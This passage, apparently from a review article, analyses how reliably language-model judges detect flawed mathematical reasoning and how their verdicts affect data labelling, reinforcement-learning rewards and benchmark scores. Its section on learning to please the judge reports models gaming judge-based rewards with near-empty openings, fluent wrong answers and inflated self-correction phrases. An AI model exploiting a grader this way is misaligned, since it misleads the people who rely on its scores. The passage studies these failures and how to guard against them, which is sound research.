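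Ignoring DeepSeek's less confident flags would not help. Each judge also estimated the probability that a trace contained an error. For a randomly chosen pair of one flawed and one sound trace, DeepSeek gave the flawed one the higher estimate about 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with about 90% for Claude Fable 5.

How often a judge flags traces is also a poor indicator of its ability to detect flawed reasoning. Qwen3-32B flagged more than twice as many traces as Qwen2.5-72B, but both performed close to chance.

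### What a flag is worth when the answer is right

False alarms matter most among correct answers, where real errors are rarer. As calculated earlier, an average judge would raise about 12 correct flags and 45 false alarms on the 24 unsound and 130 sound traces with a correct answer. The specificity behind that estimate, 0.655, is the average for the whole study, because every sound trace had a correct answer. The sensitivity is a weighted average of the figures that Yeadon and colleagues report for repaired or abandoned errors (0.453 on 8 traces), errors in supplementary claims (0.446 on 7), errors that did not change the result (0.571 on 7) and load-bearing errors (0.875 on 2):

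(8 × 0.453 + 7 × 0.446 + 7 × 0.571 + 2 × 0.875) / 24 ≈ 0.52

About 22% of the average judge's flags would be correct. Random flags would be correct 16% of the time, so a flag from this judge is only weak evidence of an error. A pass is also only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, since about 12% of the traces the judge passed would contain an error.

The next table shows what happens to the same 154 traces when the judge improves in different ways.

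| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.655 | 12.5 | 45 | 22% |
| 1.00 | 0.655 | 24 | 45 | 35% |
| 0.52 | 0.90 | 12.5 | 13 | 49% |
| 0.52 | 0.961 | 12.5 | 5 | 71% |
| 0.26 | 0.961 | 6 | 5 | 55% |

If a judge still raised 45 false alarms, two-thirds of its flags would be wrong even if it caught every error. A judge that flagged only on stronger evidence could miss three-quarters of the errors and still be right about most of its flags.

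Claude Fable 5 is close to this second kind of judge. Its published rates imply 77 correct flags and 5 false alarms overall. The false-certificate test results imply that 65 to 70 of the correct flags were on traces with wrong answers, which leaves 7 to 12 for the 24 solutions that reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. So 58% to 71% of its flags on correct answers were right, but it caught at most half of those 24 unsound solutions. It is reasonable to take its flags seriously, but not to treat a pass as proof that the reasoning was sound.

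These figures assume that the labels are right. If five of the average judge's 45 false alarms were real errors the annotators had missed, the share of correct flags would rise from 22% to about 31%. But the flags would be almost useless to someone who cared only about load-bearing errors, because fewer than two of the 57 would point to one.

A similar problem occurs in simple arithmetic. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 300 solutions to grade-school problems, of which 35 were wrong. Only about 20% of the mistakes it reported were real, even though it could see the problem as well as the solution. When the solver revised its work in response, it fixed 23 wrong solutions and broke 29 correct ones.

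### Asking for explanations and corrections

Some prompts include an instruction to justify the verdict, which is meant to make the judge think more carefully. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested this on over 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, each with one correct and one buggy program. Five models had to decide, without running the code, whether a program met its written requirements.

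The researchers compared three prompts that gave the judge the same information. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows how often the judges rejected correct programs on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks. The last column comes from a repeat run of the third prompt, done as a baseline for another experiment.

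| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Mistral Small | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false-alarm rate for every model in the first run. The increase for Gemini disappeared in the repeat, and the two Claude runs differed by ten percentage points, so small differences in this table are not meaningful. The effect on GPT-4o, however, is far too large to be noise. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. For example, it made Mistral reject fewer correct programs.

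The longer prompts made GPT-4o miss fewer bugs but reject many more correct programs. On MBPP, the largest benchmark, it accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it gave only a verdict. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones. On HumanEval, its balanced accuracy fell from about 0.86 to 0.63.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false alarms. Almost half were general claims of faulty logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Imagined mistakes at a boundary, such as confusing "less than" with "at most", accounted for 13%, and misreadings of the task for 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

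These are also plausible ways to reject a sound mathematical argument. But the experiment doesn't show that analysing a solution before deciding makes a judge less accurate, because all three prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation usually came too late to change it. An automated check found 61 cases in which GPT-4o contradicted itself. In 93% of them, it rejected the program and then wrote an explanation that supported accepting it. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the judge should find something to fix.

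The results are therefore most relevant to prompts that ask for a verdict and then a reason, as Yeadon and colleagues did, and less relevant to the Reasoning Soundness Check, which asks for the analysis first. They also cast some doubt on the idea that a judge will make fewer careless accusations if it has to explain them, as the prompt by Mang and colleagues requires. It is unclear how large the effect would be in mathematics, because most of the models tested are old and the study contains no reasoning traces.

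One remedy from the study requires running the program. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, the researchers tested both versions. They overruled the judge if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. Average false-alarm rates fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though missed bugs increased slightly. These reductions are less impressive because the tests included the benchmark's own, which a correct program should pass anyway. A judge could similarly recompute a disputed line in a calculation, but most steps in a proof have no equivalent test.

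### A list of errors and a verdict for each step

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt designs on mathematics. Its dataset, MathOlympiadEval, contains 204 competition problems with solutions by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Mathematics graduate students labelled the reasoning in three rounds of review. They judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of 117 solutions with correct answers.

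The judge either gave one verdict on the whole solution or judged each step separately and rejected the solution if any step failed. The researchers tried each method's prompt with and without a list of errors to check for: guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and logical fallacies. They call the step-by-step method with the list ParaStepVerifier. The table shows F1 scores for finding flawed solutions.

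| Judge | One verdict | One verdict, with list | Each step | Each step, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

The list helped every judge, and step-by-step checking without the list helped all of them except Gemini. With both changes, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as well as the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the simplest prompt (83.3), at about a tenth of the cost.

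However, these scores give no credit for passing sound solutions, so a judge can raise its score just by flagging more solutions. This is a serious problem in the part of the dataset from the OpenMathReasoning collection. That part has 30 sound and 26 flawed solutions, and 22 of the flawed ones have correct answers. A judge that flagged all 56 would score 63.4, higher than any of the four judges scored with the simplest prompt.

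Guo and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them for Gemini 2.0 Flash if the published scores cover all 56 solutions, because only one set of counts then fits each score.

| Prompt | Flawed solutions flagged, out of 26 | Sound solutions flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 16 | 9 |
| One verdict, with list | 22 | 12 |
| Each step | 16 | 11 |
| Each step, with list | 22 | 10 |

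Adding the list made Gemini catch six more flawed solutions, whether it gave one verdict or several. With a single verdict, it also raised three more false alarms. Checking each step did not help Gemini catch more flawed solutions, and the effect on false alarms was too small to interpret. The list therefore improved Gemini's judgment rather than just making it flag more solutions, sound or flawed. The other judges' scores are consistent with several sets of counts, so it is unclear whether the list improved their judgment too.

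The wording may also have exaggerated the benefit of the list. The simplest prompt calls for an analysis "explaining how the proof correctly solves the problem", which could encourage the judge to defend the solution. The list was in a separate section, along with an instruction to check carefully for every error on it. A fairer comparison would have started with a neutral prompt.

### Why checking every step can multiply false alarms

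A judge that checks each step separately is more likely to reject a sound solution the longer it is. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently of the others, it would reject 5% of sound solutions with five steps and 63% of those with 100. This risk was low in MathOlympiadEval because its solutions averaged only about five steps.

When Yeadon and colleagues showed their judges the physics traces, which were longer, one step at a time, the judges missed 42% of the flawed traces, up from 38% when they saw the whole trace. They located the first error exactly in 20% of the flawed traces, down from 26%. A program that must stop a model before it acts would also have to judge without seeing the later steps.

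On average, however, false alarms did not increase. A miss rate of 0.422 and a balanced accuracy of 0.614 imply a specificity of about 0.65, almost the same as with whole traces. DeepSeek raised fewer false alarms, flagging 82% of sound traces instead of 92%. The lower balanced accuracy therefore came mainly from missed errors. The judges may have been less ready to flag a single step than a whole trace, which would have offset the extra chances to raise a false alarm.

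This balance may not hold for longer traces. Claude Fable 5 passed 96.7% of sound traces in this test. If these had ten steps each, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.3% per step. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 28% of sound traces with 100 steps. The figure could be lower, because a judge's mistakes may cluster in the same traces.

Checking every step can also make a judge look better at finding errors than it is. A false alarm on a sound step still counts as catching a flawed trace if the real error is elsewhere in it. A judge that flagged 4% of steps at random would be credited with catching about a third of flawed ten-step traces. The share of errors that a judge locates correctly is harder to inflate this way.

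### One general judge or four specialists

Another way to divide the work is by type of flaw. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built the IneqMath benchmark from difficult problems about inequalities. The solver has to find the best constant in an inequality or decide which of two expressions is larger. One judge checks the final answer, and four others each look for a single flaw:

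- **Toy cases:** the solver draws a general conclusion from a few numerical examples.
- **Logical gaps:** the solver skips an important step or makes a claim without justification.
- **Numerical approximation:** the solver replaces an exact value such as √2 with 1.414 in a way that affects the argument. Approximations used only for intuition are acceptable.
- **Numerical computation:** the solver makes an arithmetic mistake. The judge converts the calculations into computer code to check them.

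The researchers first tried a single judge that assessed the final answer and all four flaws together. They report that it agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The specialist judges did much better on their individual questions, with 91% accuracy for toy cases and 96% for both logical gaps and approximations, but only 71% for computation.

This comparison favours the specialists, because the general judge had to get a combined verdict right while each specialist answered one narrow question. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it, so a single false alarm rejects sound work. If four specialists each wrongly and independently flagged 5% of sound solutions, together they would reject about 19%. A fair comparison would need the accuracy of the specialists' combined verdict, but the 91% that Sheng and colleagues report is the average accuracy of the five separate judges,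 including the answer checker, which made no mistakes.

Across the models tested, average accuracy fell from 43% when only the answer counted to 5% when a solution also had to pass all four specialist judges. Logical gaps were the most common reason for failure, flagged in 85% of solutions. Many of these solutions may really have gaps, since guessing the best constant correctly doesn't prove that it is the best. But the figure also depends on how much justification the judge requires.

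### What the judge can see

A better prompt cannot make up for missing information. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho varied the information they gave judges on seven public datasets. Most of the tests checked whether a text agrees with its source, so the results apply only indirectly to reasoning traces. On one set of 1,100 claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

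On news summaries, showing the judge the source article helped by reducing false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it saw only the summary and 31% when it also saw the article. Adding a good reference summary alongside the article raised the rate to 70%. The researchers suggest that the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. A judge with a reference solution could similarly reject a valid proof that uses a different method. But on questions with only one acceptable answer, a reference answer made the judge more accurate.

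Kumar and colleagues also tested changes to the instructions. Asking whether a response satisfied every requirement, instead of whether it was good, reduced false alarms on satisfied requirements from 55% to 41%. In another test, they numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for every complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. A prompt could likewise require a judge of reasoning traces to cite the line or condition that a faulty step contradicts, but the researchers did not test this.

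Giving a judge a longer list of things to check can increase false alarms. In an instruction-following task, a judge given a list of 25 types of requirement found 7.7 percentage points more of the violations, but its false-alarm rate rose by 19 points. A much shorter list of errors worked better in the mathematics experiment by Guo and colleagues.

None of these five studies compares different lists of reasoning flaws on the same traces. Guo and colleagues tested one list against no list, and Sheng and colleagues tested each specialist only on its own flaw. The five studies therefore don't show how many of the Reasoning Soundness Check's flags result from its rules against self-correction and redundant steps. To find out, researchers could run the prompt with all five categories and again without those two, using the same judge and the same traces with correct answers. Any extra flags on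 valid derivations in the first run would then reflect the broader definition of a flaw rather than the judge's ability to follow an argument.

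## What the verdicts are used for, and what a wrong verdict costs

How much wrong flags matter depends on how researchers use the verdicts. If a judge wrongly flags one sound solution in six, a program that learns from its labels may only run more slowly. But a model trained on the same verdicts may learn to avoid sound methods, and a benchmark score based on them may be too low.

### Labelling data

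Ziashahabi and colleagues use the verdicts to help decide which of a small model's proposed tokens a larger model can safely accept. The standard method rejects many harmless tokens because the larger model gives them a lower probability than the small model does. The researchers trained a classifier to override these rejections.

They labelled a rejected token critical if the larger model's success rate with it was less than 80% of the rate without it. Otherwise, they labelled it safe and gave the judge the median-length completion among the correct ones containing the token. If the judge called the reasoning unsound, they changed the label to critical.

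The judge can only change labels from safe to critical, so a false alarm reduces speed, while a miss can reduce accuracy. The loss of speed is limited because a classifier that treated every token as critical would restore the standard method. A miss leaves a token labelled safe, but that token has already passed the completion test, so the miss does damage mainly when the test was misleading.

The table shows how the classifier trades accuracy for speed. Speeds are relative to the larger model working alone.

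| Method | Grade-school accuracy | Speed | AIME24 accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 94% | 1.00 | 73% | 1.00 |
| Standard method | 94% | 1.57 | 73% | 1.69 |
| Classifier, cautious setting | 93.7% | 1.95 | 69.6% | 1.95 |
| Classifier, permissive setting | 93% | 2.46 | 57% | 2.51 |

The researchers trained the classifier only on grade-school problems, so the large drop on AIME24 doesn't show that the judge missed flaws. They labelled 3,657 of 32,619 tokens (11%) critical, but do not report how many of those labels came from the judge or how well the classifier works without the judge's labels.

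The judge's prompt also doesn't identify the token in question, so a needless remark about an oven several lines after a harmless token could get that token labeled critical.

### Rewarding sound reasoning in training

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same problem, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

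A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that response again. If four of eight responses have the correct answer and only the answer counts, each of the four gets an advantage of +1, including any that reached 1/4 by cancelling the sixes in 16/64.

To estimate how often such training rewards mistakes, Xie and colleagues had a judge check each step of about 1,000 solutions by a small model. In solutions with correct answers, the judge marked 18% of the steps wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one such step. In solutions with wrong answers, it marked half of the steps correct, and training on answers alone would discourage those steps too. The judge's mistakes also affect these figures.

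Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a score for the reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each problem and used it to score sample solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a small model, the Rubric Reward Model, to reproduce those scores, and used its scores as the reward when training another small model. For comparison, they trained a second copy of that model, rewarding only correct answers.

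The main measure, Verified Pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that a judge accepts. On AIME2024, the answer-trained model had a Verified Pass@1024 of 26.7%, and the rubric-trained model had 62.6%. Miracle steps, where the correct result appears without a derivation, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips. In the problem about the repeatedly reflected point, for example, the rubric-trained model correctly proved that two rounds return the point to its start. It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check, and the analysis lists this as an error.

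Gemini's verdicts also determined which solutions counted as verified. Because the reward model was trained on Gemini's scores, the trained model might have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. The researchers tested this by comparing Gemini's verdicts with human labels on 859 solutions with correct answers.

| | Answer-trained model | Rubric-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers checked | 403 | 457 |
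| Unsound according to humans | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Unsound solutions Gemini passed | 8 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| Sound solutions Gemini flagged | 41 (16%) | 52 (17%) |

Gemini was not more lenient towards the rubric-trained model. But in the human labels, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning fell only from 38% to 33%, which is a much smaller improvement than the main result and could be chance. Verified Pass@1024 can rise steeply even when most solutions stay the same, because one sound solution in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved.

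The reward model also made mistakes, as 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 were unsound. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a much stronger model.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie and colleagues assign credit more precisely by applying the reward for each rubric item only to the step that the judge linked to it. They calculate the reward for the final answer separately. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

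| Training reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

This is good evidence that the method improves answers, because the accuracy figures come from reference answers and do not depend on the judge. The evidence that it improves reasoning is weaker. On AIME 2025, a judge found a correct answer and no faulty steps in 14 of 30 solutions (46.7%), compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) for the model trained with one rubric score per response. A difference of four solutions could easily be due to chance.

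The judge used in training agreed with human annotators on 89% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. Replacing it with a much smaller model lowered average accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Training can still work despite many random errors, because they push the model in different directions and partly cancel out. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them.

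### Learning to please the judge

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model ended up writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them as correct.

The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten nearly empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 91% of grade-school problems, compared with 34% for o1, 21% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude accepted a single blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in the MATH dataset.

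The results show that a judge can approve a response with no substance. These judges had to decide whether a response matched a reference answer, however, so we can't tell from the results how often a judge of reasoning would accept an empty argument. Removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on grade-school problems from 88% to zero, possibly because the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own answer with the reference.

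Zhao and colleagues also trained two judges on 20,000 extra examples in which a response contained only an opening sentence and the correct verdict was "no". Both judges then accepted each of the ten empty responses at most 5.4% of the time on every dataset.

Later work suggests that models rarely discover such tricks by themselves. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that a model can exploit a judge's weakness only if the model sometimes writes text that triggers that weakness. They multiplied how often a model produced each kind of empty response by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the kind of response with the highest product was the first to spread.

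The researchers had planted these responses in the model's earlier training. Without that step, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where few responses earn a reward, so an undeserved reward has more influence. Some newer judges accepted almost none of the empty responses.

Fluent wrong solutions are harder to rule out. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school problems using judges that saw no reference answer. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. In another, the children in a problem drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the judge accepted the model's total of 31 instead of 41.

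Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool. Wang also trained the two models with the true answers as the reward. The larger one improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the training method alone does not explain why it failed to improve when the judges supplied the reward. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even with the true answers.

Judges that reason before deciding may be safer to use in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with such judges also scored higher with a separate, stronger judge, while models trained with judges that did not reason severely exploited those judges' weaknesses. But the stronger judge was also a language model and could share some of the training judges' weaknesses.

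Models could also raise their scores by appearing to check their work. Xie and colleagues believe this happened when they trained a model with one rubric score per response. The model's average number of self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per response, and 48% of its responses repeated themselves in loops. With step-by-step rewards, the figures were 14.8 phrases and 26.5%. However, 57% of responses already looped before training. The researchers also give no figures for a model rewarded on answers alone, so the extra self-correction may come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

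*SCOPE-RL* gives no reward for wrong answers, which prevents a model from being rewarded for empty text. The model can still be rewarded for unsound reasoning that ends in the correct answer, and judges are least reliable in those cases.

### Benchmark scores that depend on a judge

Researchers often report Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts has the correct answer. With many attempts, lucky guesses become a serious problem. AIME problems have 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which uses Pass@K to compare models before and after training, acknowledges that this problem grows with K.

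Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning. It is the same idea as Verified Pass@N. If a model makes G attempts at a problem and D of them have both a correct answer and reasoning that passes the judge, the score for that problem is:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

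Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two of four attempts have the correct answer, but only one of those has sound reasoning. Pass@2 is then 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50.

One of their examples is a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square. The squared diagonal of that square is 960, but the model miscalculated it as 480, which happens to be the correct answer to the problem. Pass@K counts this attempt as a success, but CoT-Pass@K does not, because the judge caught the false assumption.

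The judge's mistakes affect the score differently as the number of attempts grows. The next table uses the error rates from the human check of Gemini, which passed 3% of unsound solutions and flagged 17% of sound ones. The model never solves Problem A soundly, but it reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning in 5% of attempts. It solves Problem B soundly in 5% of attempts and otherwise gets it wrong. The figures assume the judge's errors are independent.

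| Attempts | A: true score | A: judged score | B: true score | B: judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.15% | 5% | 4.2% |
| 64 | 0% | 9% | 96% | 93% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

With one attempt, false alarms lower the score slightly and misses hardly affect it. With 1,024 attempts, false alarms no longer affect the score, but even a 3% miss rate makes problem A look solved most of the time. Misses would inflate the score less if the model kept repeating the same flawed argument and the judge flagged it every time.

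Wen and colleagues ran their judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, three times on each solution. They report scores for solutions that passed every time, most of the time, or at least once. Suppose each run independently missed 10% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of sound ones. Requiring all three passes would reduce misses to 0.1% but raise false alarms to 43%. Requiring only one pass out of three would reduce false alarms to 0.5% but raise misses to 27%.

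Running the same judge again helps less if it keeps making the same mistake. The rubric judge used by Xie and colleagues, for example, gave the same verdict 98.3% of the time when rerun. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand but do not report their judge's error rate.

### Can rewarding answers improve reasoning?

Wen and colleagues used their measure, CoT-Pass@K, to argue that training on answers alone can also encourage sound reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained that way. The original model caught up on Pass@K as the number of attempts grew, but the trained version stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

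Flawed reasoning that the judge missed probably did not create the gap on AIME. The original model more often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so misses would have raised its score more, narrowing the gap. False alarms are a more plausible source of bias, because the judge is prompted to count missing steps as errors and could penalize a model that writes tersely.

The researchers also give a mathematical argument. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of responses, the average advantages are:

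sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, training on answers makes sound reasoning more likely on average. For example, suppose 30 of 100 responses are sound, and that 27 of the 30 sound responses and 21 of the 70 unsound ones have the correct answer. The average advantage is then +0.84 for sound responses and −0.36 for unsound ones.

This is compatible with the concern that training on answers rewards bad reasoning, because each of the 21 unsound correct solutions still gets the same advantage, +1.04, as each sound correct one. Unsound reasoning becomes less common only because it reaches the correct answer less often. A trick that reached the correct answer 80% of the time would beat the group's 48% average and become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning in such cases.

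A group of responses also provides no training signal once every answer in it is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. After 180 steps of the paper's training run, almost all answers to the easier questions were correct, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of the reasoning.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure, Cover@τ, that needs no judge. It counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts are correct, so a model that relies on random guesses scores poorly when τ is high. But the measure cannot detect an invalid method that always gives the right answer to a given problem. A model that cancelled the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 on every attempt would get full marks for that problem at any threshold.
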